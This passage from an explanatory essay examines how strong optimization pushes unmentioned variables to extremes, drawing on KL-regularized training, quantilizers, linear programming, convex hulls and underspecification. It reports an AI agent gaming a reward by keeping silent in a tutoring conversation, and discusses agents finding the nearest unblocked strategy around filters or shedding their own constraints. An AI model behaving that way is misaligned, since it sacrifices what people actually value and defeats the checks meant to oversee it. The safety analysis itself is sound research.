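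Researchers disagree about whether limits on optimization are worth the lost capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that a weaker search makes an agent worse at planning in general, even where strong planning would do no harm, so the safety gain would probably not justify the loss. It favours limiting how far ahead an agent plans instead. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit fixed on principle, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimization of a proxy will turn harmful. The recommender in the previous section supports their worry. When the proxy had reached 95% of its maximum, users were still better off than at the start, so a designer watching the results would have had little warning.

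### What an anchor does to an unmentioned variable

As a related safeguard, developers of language models commonly train the model to earn reward but subtract a penalty when its behaviour moves away from that of an earlier model. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution π and a base distribution p, the KL divergence is the average of log(π/p) over outcomes drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when π often produces outcomes that are rare under p.

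Let x stand for the variables in the objective f and y for an unmentioned variable. The agent chooses π to maximize

E[f(x)] − β KL(π ‖ p),

where the average is over π and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of what the best π looks like. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives log π = log p + f/β + a constant, so

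π(x, y) = p(x, y) e^(f(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The base distribution factors into p(x) p(y given x), and the exponential contains no y. Summing over y therefore gives π(x) = p(x) e^(f(x)/β) / Z, and dividing the joint distribution by this leaves

π(y given x) = p(y given x).

The agent changes how often each x occurs but leaves the distribution of y for each x unchanged. The penalty is the sum of two terms, one for changing how often each x occurs and one for changing the distribution of y for a given x. A change of the second kind increases the penalty without helping the agent achieve its goal.

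*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base distribution as a prior and the reward as evidence. Because f depends only on x, the reward is evidence about x alone, and it changes the distribution of y only to the extent that y depends on x under the prior.

Suppose x and y are normally distributed under p, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.1. The average of y for a given x is then 0.1x. If f(x) = x and β = 0.2, optimization moves the average of x from 0 to 5, and the average of y moves by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Under p, a value of x as high as 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million draws, while a y of 0.5 is unremarkable. An agent that maximized x would push y to its limit if doing so increased x even slightly.

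With a correlation of 0.9, y would move by 4.5. The anchor keeps y near its expected value under the base distribution given the new x, and that value may itself be extreme. For example, if the only growers who picked record crops worked every waking hour, an agent anchored to growers' behaviour and strongly rewarded for yield would leave its grower with hardly any free time.

The result also describes an ideal optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical training methods optimize approximations of this objective. Different ways of mixing imitation and reward can also have different effects. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* considers agents that rate each action separately by a mix of its reward and its likeness to human behaviour, then take the highest-rated one. These agents tend to settle on one action, which might do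 unlimited hidden harm. The KL penalty applies to the whole distribution of actions, so the resulting agent still chooses at random.

### When the base distribution is itself a prediction

In practice, nobody has the true distribution of human behaviour, so developers anchor to a model that has learned to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio, Russell and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the difference between this model and the true distribution can make the anchor fail.

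An agent can have a small KL divergence from a good predictor of trusted people without being close to the people themselves. Suppose the people never perform some harmful act, but a model of them gives it a small probability ε because it can't rule the act out. The model is still very close to the people. An agent that copies the model, and so performs the act with probability ε, has zero KL from the model. But its KL from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

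For a reward-seeking agent, this matters most in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave, giving more weight to simpler ones. One absurd hypothesis is that people act normally until some event E first happens, and from then on do whatever brings the most reward. Until E happens, it makes exactly the same predictions as the sensible hypothesis that people always act normally, so no past data counts against it. If describing the extra clause takes 20 bits, the predictor gives the absurd hypothesis at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the sensible one, or about one millionth.

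After E, the agent can behave as if the absurd hypothesis were true, and this adds at most about 20 bits of KL divergence over its entire lifetime, however long that is. In the main theorem, the bound depends on how complicated it is to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward the agent aims for, not on how much the predictor has learned. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

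The derivation for x and y still holds here, but it is less reassuring. It guarantees that y stays where p predicts for a given x, and when x is unprecedented, that prediction is a guess. This applies to an x five standard deviations from the mean, which probably wouldn't appear even in a million records.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The open language model Mixtral generated the student's replies and was also the base model for the teacher. The agent's KL budget for the whole conversation was fixed at either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

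With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. Further silence used almost none, because the base model gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model would do in one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent after a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model compared transcripts and rated the unoptimized teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

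The silent teacher is a small example of optimization sacrificing an unmentioned variable, the quality of the conversation, for a measured one. It only partly supports the theorem, because the theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody could build. Cohen and colleagues also say they did not confirm one of the theorem's premises, that strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple. They did see an agent use a limited budget to switch the base model into a simple, unhuman pattern, which the base model then continued while using almost none of the budget.

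Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the trusted people assigns, and the agent asks for help when the hypotheses disagree too much for it to act. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, anchoring to this base is at least as strict as anchoring to the people themselves. No one yet knows how to compute the base efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it might limit an agent that could have done better than humans.

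### Agents that consider only a few plans

Quantilizers and KL penalties restrain an agent that would otherwise search for the best possible plan. In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that designers should not build such an agent in the first place. He criticized a common design in which one part of a system proposes plans, another grades them, and the system aims for the highest grade. Any grader will misjudge some plans, so a system that searches all possible plans for the highest grade is in effect searching for the ones the grader overrates most. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand a planner of similar intelligence.

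Turner contrasted two imaginary schoolchildren. One cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work, so he gains if he can find something that fools her. The other cares about working hard. When his friends start talking about a video game on the way to a maths lesson, he realizes that listening would make him daydream in class, so he walks away. He has compared a couple of options and picked the better one, without searching for the plan with the highest conceivable hard-work rating. He can still make mistakes, but he is not looking for them. Turner concluded that the extreme results come from the design, not from intelligence as such.

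Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that any AI capable of impressive things must carry out plans that have been very strongly selected, whatever goes on inside it. The outcome then depends on what the process selects for. If the second child's values came out slightly wrong, so that he valued challenging work for its own sake, he might enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fell. Comparing only two or three plans offers no protection by itself, because the process that produced them may already have selected strongly. Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect to lead to good results, and that many arguments from small flaws to disaster apply only to agents that aim for a high grade.

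Shah seems to have the stronger argument about unmentioned variables. Turner's argument is about errors in evaluation, but the problem in the greenhouse arises even though the scales weigh the tomatoes correctly. An agent that sincerely cares about tomatoes and nothing else makes no mistake by its own standards when it takes the grower's last free hour, so a wish to avoid mistakes won't stop it.

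If such an agent works as Turner describes, that does affect how far it would go. Suppose the yields of possible plans follow a bell curve. The best of three random plans will on average yield 0.85 standard deviations more than the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9 more. An agent that compares three familiar schedules will probably leave the grower some free evenings. This becomes less likely as the agent gets better at thinking of plans, even if it doesn't grade more of them.

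### Filters and targets

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, accepts much of the argument about extremes but denies that it settles whether AI can be safe. He grants for the sake of argument that if an AI pursues long-term outcomes extremely hard, and its values are slightly wrong, the result will be worth almost nothing to people. However, he thinks nobody has worked out the justification rigorously, and he calls brief statements like Russell's "notably insufficient". That criticism is fair to Russell's one sentence, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems supply some of the missing rigour, only for worlds that satisfy their assumptions.

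Carlsmith mainly argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and rejects options such as seizing power, not one whose values can survive extreme optimization. A program that recognizes cats can label nearly all new photographs correctly even if its idea of a cat is rather strange. If it had to produce the most cat-like image possible, every oddity in that idea would matter. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting bad options is more like labelling photographs. For example, an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

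In the greenhouse, such a rule might have the agent discard any plan that leaves the grower fewer than twenty free hours a week. The rule doesn't require a complete theory of the grower's happiness. But the agent still maximizes yield among the plans that pass, so it will probably choose one with exactly twenty free hours. If its definition of a free hour is slightly wrong and includes time on call, the highest-yield plan that passes may have the grower on call for all twenty.

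Carlsmith recognizes this difficulty, which the literature calls the nearest unblocked strategy. When a rule blocks one harmful route to a goal, the agent finds a similar route that the rule misses. A filter that wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000 is very good at judging plans that arrive at random. But if 10,000 harmful plans have higher yields than any harmless one, and the filter errs on them at the same rate, about ten will pass and the agent will pick one of them. The cat comparison therefore works much less well for an agent that searches for high-scoring options that pass the filter than for one that merely meets new options.

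His first answer is to keep dangerous options scarce by restricting what the agent can do, which in this example reduces the 10,000. His second applies when the agent pursues outcomes only because following instructions requires it. If its grasp of instructions starts to fail in a strange situation, its drive toward the outcome may fail too, which would make it less useful but not more dangerous. He agrees that a small flaw in a filter is a serious problem when the filter has to restrain a separate drive. He also worries that a large enough gain may outweigh a constraint, and that an agent with a new way of understanding the world may apply an old concept differently.

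Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, raises another doubt about motives that apply only in certain contexts, which affects both Turner's schoolchild and Carlsmith's filters. A person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays might walk past free cash, regret it on Wednesday, and take steps to behave differently the following week. Gillen argues that competent research requires at least some long-term goals, which give an agent a reason to merge its context-dependent motives or get rid of them. An agent planning next year's crop could see a rule against taking the grower's free time in much the same way as the person sees their indifference to money on Tuesdays. Gillen adds that this incentive is stronger in some cases than in others, and that it is unclear how hard it would be for an agent to remove such inconsistencies.

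## How many variables become extreme at once, and how unfamiliar the plan becomes

The greenhouse has five unmentioned variables, but an agent running a hospital or a shipping company would have thousands. How familiar a plan looks depends partly on how many of these variables reach their limits at once. A plan with only one at its limit might still look familiar. Linear programming gives an exact count for the simplest problems.

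### Counting the variables at a limit

Suppose the greenhouse agent has a list of 1,000 possible jobs, and each variable is the fraction of one job that it completes, from 0 to 1. Each job adds a fixed amount, possibly zero, to the yield and uses fixed amounts of ten limited resources, such as money, water and labour. Because the yield and the resource use are both linear, at least one of the best plans is at a corner of the feasible set, as Soares noted.

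At a corner in n dimensions, at least n independent limits hold exactly, just as three surfaces meet at the corner of a room. If only m of the limits involve combinations of variables, at least n − m of those that hold exactly must each fix a single variable at 0 or 1, so at most m variables can lie strictly between their bounds. *Probabilistic analysis of dual decomposition on two-stage stochastic integer programs* (2026) proves a version of this by removing the variables at their bounds, which leaves equations that can determine at most m unknowns.

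With 1,000 jobs and ten resources, the agent therefore does at least 990 jobs completely or not at all. With 2,000 jobs and the same ten resources, it does at least 1,990 jobs completely or not at all.

One of the first large linear programs shows the effect. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements, using a list of 77 foods. With nine requirements, some cheapest diet contains at most nine foods and leaves out at least 68. Stigler's own solution at 1939 prices used only five: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) recounts that nine clerks with desk calculators later spent about 120 working days finding the true optimum. It cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's diet. Professional dieticians' cheap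 diets cost two or three times as much because they also allowed for taste, variety and custom. Stigler noted that a slightly higher budget would buy much more variety, so most of the monotony came from the last small savings.

George Dantzig, who invented the method the clerks used, tried it on himself in the early 1950s. He wanted to lose weight without feeling hungry, so he limited the calories and maximized the weight of the food minus its water content. The computer chose from over 500 foods, and its menu was fairly plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar, which the data listed as containing no water. Dantzig removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He mixed four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had the sense not to eat too much. When Dantzig capped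 the cubes at three a day, the next menu included two pounds of bran. When he capped the bran, the menu after that included two pounds of molasses.

Salt was an unmentioned variable here, and the sequence is an early case of the nearest unblocked strategy. The caps did not produce a balanced menu because each one limits only a single variable. A cap therefore does not increase m, and the number of foods that can lie between their bounds stays the same. Caps can still make the result less strange, because three bouillon cubes are an ordinary amount even though three is now a bound. Whether a plan with 990 variables at their bounds is bizarre therefore depends on where the bounds are.

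### Boxes, balls and diminishing returns

The shape of the feasible set can completely change how many variables become extreme. Suppose the objective is the sum of 100 variables, each of which can range from −1 to 1 independently of the others. The feasible set is then a box, and the best plan sets every variable to 1.

Now suppose the squares of the variables can add up to at most 1, so the feasible set is a ball of radius 1. Any single variable can still reach 1, but only if all the others are zero. By symmetry, the best plan gives all 100 variables the same value t, with 100t² = 1, so t is 0.1. The plan lies on the surface of the ball, but each variable is only a tenth of the way from the middle of its range to the end.

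In this ball, a variable with no weight in the objective ends up at exactly zero, the middle of its range, because moving it in either direction would use up some of the limit. The recommender example had a limit of the same shape, and diversity and well-being reached their minimum there only because that minimum was also zero.

Diminishing returns have a similar effect on the variables in the objective. Suppose the agent has 100 units of money to divide between water and fertilizer. If each unit spent on water adds 3 to the yield and each unit spent on fertilizer adds 4, all the money goes to fertilizer. If the yield is instead 3√w + 4√f, where w and f are the amounts spent on water and fertilizer, the best division is 36 for water and 64 for fertilizer, so neither variable is at a limit. Another unit spent on either would then add about 0.25 to the yield.

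Variables that the objective ignores lack this protection when the shared limits are linear. *Sparse Approximation Over the Cube* (2022) proves that for any feasible plan whose variables lie between 0 and 1, there is a plan that uses exactly the same amount of each of the m resources and has at most m variables strictly between their bounds. Suppose the objective is any function, however curved, of only k of the n variables. If we hold those k at their best values and apply the result to the other n − k, we get a plan with the same score in which at least n − k − m of the others are at a bound. With 1,000 variables, ten of them in the objective, and ten resources, at least 980 variables are at a bound.

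### When many plans tie for best

These results show that at least one best plan has most variables at their bounds, but not that every best plan does. The exchange argument covers variables that use a scarce resource. The final value of an uncoupled variable, such as the greenhouse's radio station, depends on the algorithm.

Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to corner and stops at one, so it leaves an uncoupled variable at 0 or 1. Interior-point methods add a penalty that grows sharply near any boundary, which makes them finish in the centre of the set of best plans, as Rothberg (2025) explains in *Backing PDHG into a Corner*. For a single uncoupled variable x between 0 and 1, the method in effect maximizes ln x + ln(1 − x), which gives 0.5. Gradient descent, the basis of the methods that train neural networks, changes each variable in proportion to the slope of the objective in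 that direction, according to artint.info's *Optimization*. The slope is zero for an uncoupled variable, so the variable stays where it started.

Ties are common in practice. Rothberg, of the optimization software company Gurobi, collected 63 large models in which the number of variables off their bounds was at least 100,000 and at least twice what a corner would allow. To push the solutions towards a corner, he kept the original score roughly fixed and gave the solver a second objective with random weights, unrelated to the problem. In one model, it took fewer than 1,000 steps for the number of variables off their bounds to fall almost to what a corner allows. An agent with even a faint preference among plans that tie on its main goal could therefore send many otherwise free variables to their limits.

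Users of such software generally want corners. In *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025), Rothberg reports that they rarely turn off the step that converts an interior solution into a corner. One reason is that a solution with most variables at their bounds is easier to use in problems that require whole-number values.

The same count applies to decisions over time. Suppose a cart starts at rest and has to travel as far as possible in 1,000 seconds, finishing at rest. Each second its motor can push with any force from −1 to 1, so there are 1,000 variables. The only shared limit is that the forces must add up to zero, so at most one second can have an intermediate force. The best plan is full power for 500 seconds and full braking for 500. Engineers call this bang-bang control. It usually disappears if the objective also penalizes the square of the force, because the penalty is then much smaller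 for gentle pushes than for hard ones.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

A plan can differ from past cases in the values of single variables or in how those values combine. Some difference is normal, and it grows with the number of variables. Suppose the grower records 100 independent variables, each falling within its usual range in 95% of seasons. The chance that all 100 do so in one season is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, five variables fall outside their usual ranges each season. An alarm that sounded whenever any variable left its usual range would sound almost every season.

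It helps to measure all the variables together. Let each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance of a season from the average of all seasons is

r² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀².

Each term averages 1, so a typical season lies about √100 = 10 from the centre, and 95% of seasons lie between roughly 8.6 and 11.4. If one variable moves to 3 while the others stay typical, the distance rises only to about 10.4. With ten variables at 3, it is about 13.4, a distance that roughly one ordinary season in half a million would reach. With all 100 at 3, it is 30.

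The logarithm of the probability density is −r²/2 plus a constant, so it is about 50 below its peak for a typical season and 450 below for the season with every variable at 3. The density of the extreme season is therefore lower than that of a typical one by a factor of about e⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹⁷⁴, and no realistic number of records would include anything similar to it.

High density does not guarantee familiarity either. The density is highest at the exact centre, where every variable has its average value, but real seasons almost never come within a distance of 5 of it, so a perfectly average season would be strange. An interior-point solution with hundreds of ignored variables at their exact midpoints would be strange in the same way, though people are unlikely to mind an average value for a variable like radio volume.

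The best plan in the ball is also unusual in its total. Suppose past cases fill the ball evenly. In 100 dimensions, nearly all of them lie close to the surface, and each variable has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The best plan, with every variable at 0.1, looks ordinary in its distance from the centre and in each variable. But its total is 10, while the totals of past cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Fewer than one past case in ten million would have a total of even 5. Every case near the surface is about this far out along some direction, so this distance would mean little if the direction were chosen after seeing the case. Here the objective specified the direction in advance. A value hypothesis that depends on the total has not been tested on totals anywhere near 10.

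### Inside and outside the data

Machine learning researchers have long distinguished interpolation, estimating between known cases, from extrapolation, estimating beyond them. Commonly, an estimate for a new case counts as interpolation if the case lies within the convex hull of the known cases, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points on a page, the hull is the triangle with those points as its corners.

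*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that the line between points inside and outside the hull of earlier data is almost useless when there are many variables. It cites a theorem that, for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier ones as d grows, unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. The paper also tests real images, using a neural network that describes each image by 512 numbers. With ten of those numbers, 90% of the new images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share dropped to 26% with twenty numbers and 1% with thirty.

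Since image classifiers do well on such images, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull does little to predict whether a system will make mistakes. An agent's plan with 990 variables at their limits lies outside the hull, but an ordinary new season probably does too, so the hull test can't be used to distinguish them. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns of the same problem in computer models of atoms, where the test would label most possible inputs as unfamiliar.

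Later researchers have mostly looked at how near a case is to the data. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, studied systems that predict the forces between atoms. Even after they compressed the descriptions of the atoms to between ten and twenty numbers, nearly all test cases lay outside the hull, and whether a case was inside did not help predict the size of its error. They then estimated how densely the training cases were packed around each test case from how much space its nearest neighbours took up. Errors were larger where the neighbours were sparse.

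The hull is sometimes informative. In *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023), nearly all the large errors fell outside the hull in every dataset but one, although most predictions outside it were still accurate. How far outside a case lies may also matter. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that the test images in a standard collection were outside the hull, but by only about 27% of its diameter. *Everything all at once* (2025), a study of how to analyse exposure to mixtures of pesticides, describes how to calculate what share of the move from an observed mixture to a proposed one lies beyond the hull. The same measure would suit the greenhouse. The study also points out that a case inside the hull can have little or no data near it. If every past season was either hot and wet or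 cool and dry, a season halfway between them is inside the hull but unlike any of the records.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a more radical kind of novelty in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). Hyperpolation is his word for making estimates about directions in which the data never varied. Perhaps the greenhouse had the same glass roof in all twenty seasons, and the agent now proposes to replace it with black plastic and artificial light. Neither interpolation nor extrapolation from the records covers that change. Ord shows that a good guess is sometimes possible. For instance, a complicated wavy curve may be a slice through a simple circular ripple. But infinitely many surfaces contain the same curve, so choosing one requires a preference for some kinds of surface, such as simple ones.

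Ord's category also includes more cases when there are few records. Two points define a line and three define a plane, so twenty seasons can span at most 19 dimensions. If the grower describes each season by 1,000 variables, almost any new season, even an ordinary one, will fall outside that 19-dimensional space.

### If a few factors drive everything

The numbers so far apply to independent variables, but real variables tend to move together. A heatwave raises the temperature, water use and the electricity bill at once. If 100 variables were exact copies of one underlying factor, all of them would be above 3 whenever one was, which happens about once in 740 cases.

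Several results suggest that the number of underlying factors is often small. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) examined networks that describe each image by 128 numbers. He trained a second network to compress those numbers into fewer and then reconstruct the originals. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to classify the images as accurately as before. In this compressed form, most test images were inside the hull. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates the number of effective dimensions from how fast models improve as they grow, getting values from about 5 for mathematics to 26 for language.

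Fewer factors make an extreme plan much less improbable, but five are enough to make it very rare. If the factors are independent and standard normal, then setting every factor to 3 has these effects:

| Independent factors | Typical distance from centre | Distance with every factor at 3 | Fall in log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 26 | 5.1 | 15.3 | 104 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 400 |

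A fall of 20 already means a density about 500 million times lower than for a typical case.

The objection also assumes that the factors constrain the agent as well as the data. Suppose temperature and watering each have mean 0 and variance 1 in the records, with a correlation of 0.9, because the grower always waters more in hot weather. The distance from the centre should now take the correlation into account:

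r² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19.

A hot, wet season at (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1. A hot, dry season at (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9, though each variable is just as far from its own average. The agent cannot choose the hot, dry season if physics forces heat and water to move together. But if they move together only because of the grower's habits, an agent with separate controls for each can choose that season, and the correlation makes it far more unusual than it would be if the variables were independent.

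This limits what the low estimates of dimension can show. They describe photographs people took and text people wrote, not everything an optimizer could produce. The objection succeeds when the agent has only a few controls and they move everything else in familiar ways. It is weakest for an agent that can adjust many things separately, which is the kind of agent the original argument is about.

Unfamiliar cases can also be harmless when the function being estimated is smooth enough. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies when estimates beyond the data remain stable with very many variables. If the unknown function is increasingly smooth in the later variables on the list, estimates can safely extend further beyond the data in those directions. A grower's satisfaction may well be this smooth in the colour of the flowerpots, but it is less likely to be in hours of sleep, where going from four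 hours to none matters much more than going from eight to seven.

### If the number of variables depends on the description

The number of variables in a greenhouse depends on how we choose to describe it. Its temperature could be one number for the whole season or thousands of hourly readings, so a plan that keeps the heaters at full power could have one variable at a limit or thousands. Dividing the variables more finely can therefore produce a more alarming count for the same plan.

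The number of variables at extreme values also depends on the choice of axes. In the ball, the best plan had all 100 variables at 0.1. We can rotate the axes, without changing the plan or the feasible set, so that one new variable measures distance along the plan's direction and the other 99 measure distance in directions at right angles to it. The plan then has one variable at its maximum of 1 and 99 at zero.

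The distance that takes correlations into account and membership of the convex hull both stay the same if the grower switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit or replaces two variables by their sum and difference. Both can change if the variables are transformed nonlinearly. Bonnasse-Gahot illustrates this with a line segment between two training cases. Every point on the segment is inside the hull, but if two artificial neurons respond to position on the line with bell-shaped curves, plotting one response against the other bends the segment into an arc. All the points between the ends are then outside the hull. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides of the dispute about hulls are probably right for this reason, since most predictions lie outside the hull in the full description but are close to interpolation in a suitable compressed one.

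In practice, too, the choice of description can make something look more or less novel. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) tested models on groups of materials left out of the training data, such as everything containing a particular element. The models did well on most of these tests, even though the tests sounded hard. In the models' internal descriptions, much of the supposedly new material lay within the region the training data covered.

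The objection is therefore valid against any raw count of extremes, including the 990 out of 1,000. The effect remains, however, because describing a plan differently changes neither the plan nor what happens to the grower. A useful count would include only variables that someone has a reason to care about separately, such as the grower's sleep, the neighbours' water and the safety of the fruit. It probably would not include a thousand hourly readings of one thermometer. There would be far fewer than 1,000 variables left, but a value hypothesis might include or leave out any of them.

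## Why value hypotheses that fit the same data disagree on unfamiliar plans

A record helps decide between two value hypotheses only if they rate it differently. If the grower was happy with a season and both hypotheses predicted that, the record supports both equally, and so would a thousand more like it. When two hypotheses agree on every case in the training data, the data give no reason to prefer either one, however well both fit.

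In a talk that MIRI published in 2017, Jessica Taylor gave the example of a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs. People know that wild cats are also cats, but the pictures don't show this. "House cat" and "any member of the cat family" both sort every training picture correctly, and they would disagree only on something like a picture of a leopard. Taylor pointed out that even a system with superhuman accuracy on the original kind of picture might not generalize as a person would.

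### The story of the tanks

AI researchers often explain the problem with a story about tanks. In Soares's version, somebody photographed empty woods on one day and woods with hidden tanks on the next. A classifier learned to tell the two sets apart and did extremely well on photographs its makers had held back for testing, but it did badly on new ones. The first day had been sunny and the second cloudy, so the classifier had learned to detect brightness. The held-back photographs could not reveal this because they came from the same two days.

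The tank story is a fable, and its versions conflict. In Arbital's version, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty field is under cloud. In Taylor and colleagues' version, a network had to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. They and Soares both cite a 1992 essay by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. That essay, quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, describes woods with and without tanks and already calls the story a legend.

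*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many more versions. In one, the network must tell real tanks from plywood ones. In another, it responds to shadows, because the tanks were photographed in the morning and the empty range after lunch. The essay concludes that the incident probably never happened, and that the story probably grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. It also mentions a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them. One writer retold this as an accident, but the researchers had trained the classifier badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice.

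Taylor and colleagues relay an account from the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich that is better evidence than the fable. His laboratory made microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier identified the bugs with remarkable accuracy by using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which changed from day to day.

Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification, a name that became common after a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues. They trained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The classifiers did almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on blurred or pixelated ones. In 2022, Lee, Yao and Finn deliberately used underspecification by training several classifiers together to give the same answers on labelled images and different answers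 on new, unlabelled ones. This reveals different interpretations that fit the same labels.

Arbital distinguishes inductive ambiguity, in which the examples fit more than one plausible idea, from uncertainty about where a boundary lies. A learner that has settled on classifying pictures by brightness may still lack a precise threshold. It could find one by requesting labels for pictures of medium brightness, without ever evaluating the hypothesis that the labels depend on tanks.

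### The region of disagreement

Let V be the set of all hypotheses under consideration that are consistent with the data. Machine learning researchers call it the version space. If each hypothesis h answers yes or no to every case x, the region of disagreement is

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}.

No training case lies in this region, because every hypothesis in V gives each training case its recorded answer. A new case from outside the region doesn't shrink V if its true answer is the one all the hypotheses give. Only cases inside the region can eliminate some hypotheses and keep others. For hypotheses that give ratings instead of yes or no, we can define the region as the set of plans on which two hypotheses differ by more than some tolerance.

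Steve Hanneke, a learning theorist, introduced a number in 2007 that describes how large this region is when the remaining hypotheses are all nearly right. Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011) describes it informally as the rate at which the region collapses. The definition starts from a distribution D of ordinary cases. The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they disagree on a case drawn from D. Write B(h*, r) for the set of hypotheses within distance r of the true one, h*. The disagreement coefficient is then

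θ = the supremum, over all r > 0, of Pr[x is in DIS(B(h*, r))] / r,

where the supremum is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) gives this formula in a study of how systems can learn rewards from people.

Suppose the grower is satisfied with any season that has at least 50 free hours a week, and that free time in ordinary seasons is spread evenly between 30 and 80 hours. The hypotheses differ only in this threshold. Those wrong about at most 2% of seasons have thresholds between 49 and 51 hours. They disagree with one another only about seasons in that range, which are 4% of the total. The ratio of 4% to 2% is 2, and it is the same for every other small distance, so θ is 2.

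The coefficient can be much larger. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of season and the grower likes all of them. Under each of 100 rival hypotheses, the grower dislikes a different kind and likes the rest. Each rival is wrong about only 1% of seasons, but for every season there is a rival that is wrong about it, so θ is 100. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) uses a case of this form to show the worst that can happen. The learner has to see every kind of season to eliminate all the rivals.

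Hanneke's *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) shows that if a learner can choose which cases a person labels, and the labels contain no errors, the number of labels it needs grows roughly in proportion to θ. Researchers are still working out the value of θ for particular kinds of hypothesis, such as decision trees in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026).

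A low coefficient is much less reassuring for an agent that makes plans, because the definition weights each disagreement by how often it comes up in ordinary cases. In the threshold example, free time never falls below 30 hours, so two hypotheses that differ only about seasons with less free time are at distance zero. An agent that schedules no free time for the grower creates a case that contributed nothing to θ. Taylor and colleagues similarly note that guarantees in this field no longer hold when a system's actions affect the cases it meets, as when spammers change their messages in response to spam filters. A planning agent can cause the same shift without an opponent by choosing an unusual plan.

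### An example with three variables

Linear hypotheses are the easiest way to see how much two hypotheses can disagree. We use three new variables for the greenhouse: x₁ is the number of crates of tomatoes the grower picks each week, x₂ is the grower's days off, and x₃ is the number of crates people eat. In every recorded season, people ate everything the grower picked, so x₃ equals x₁ in the data.

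Hypothesis A rates a season at 2x₁ + x₂, and hypothesis B rates it at x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The two give the same rating to every season on record because x₃ equals x₁ in all of them. Now suppose the agent discovers that very heavy spraying raises the crop to ten crates but makes the tomatoes inedible.

| Season (picked, days off, eaten) | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 3) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
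| (10, 1, 10) | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| (6, 1, 2) | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| (10, 1, 0) | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| (20, 1, 0) | 41 | 21 | 20 |

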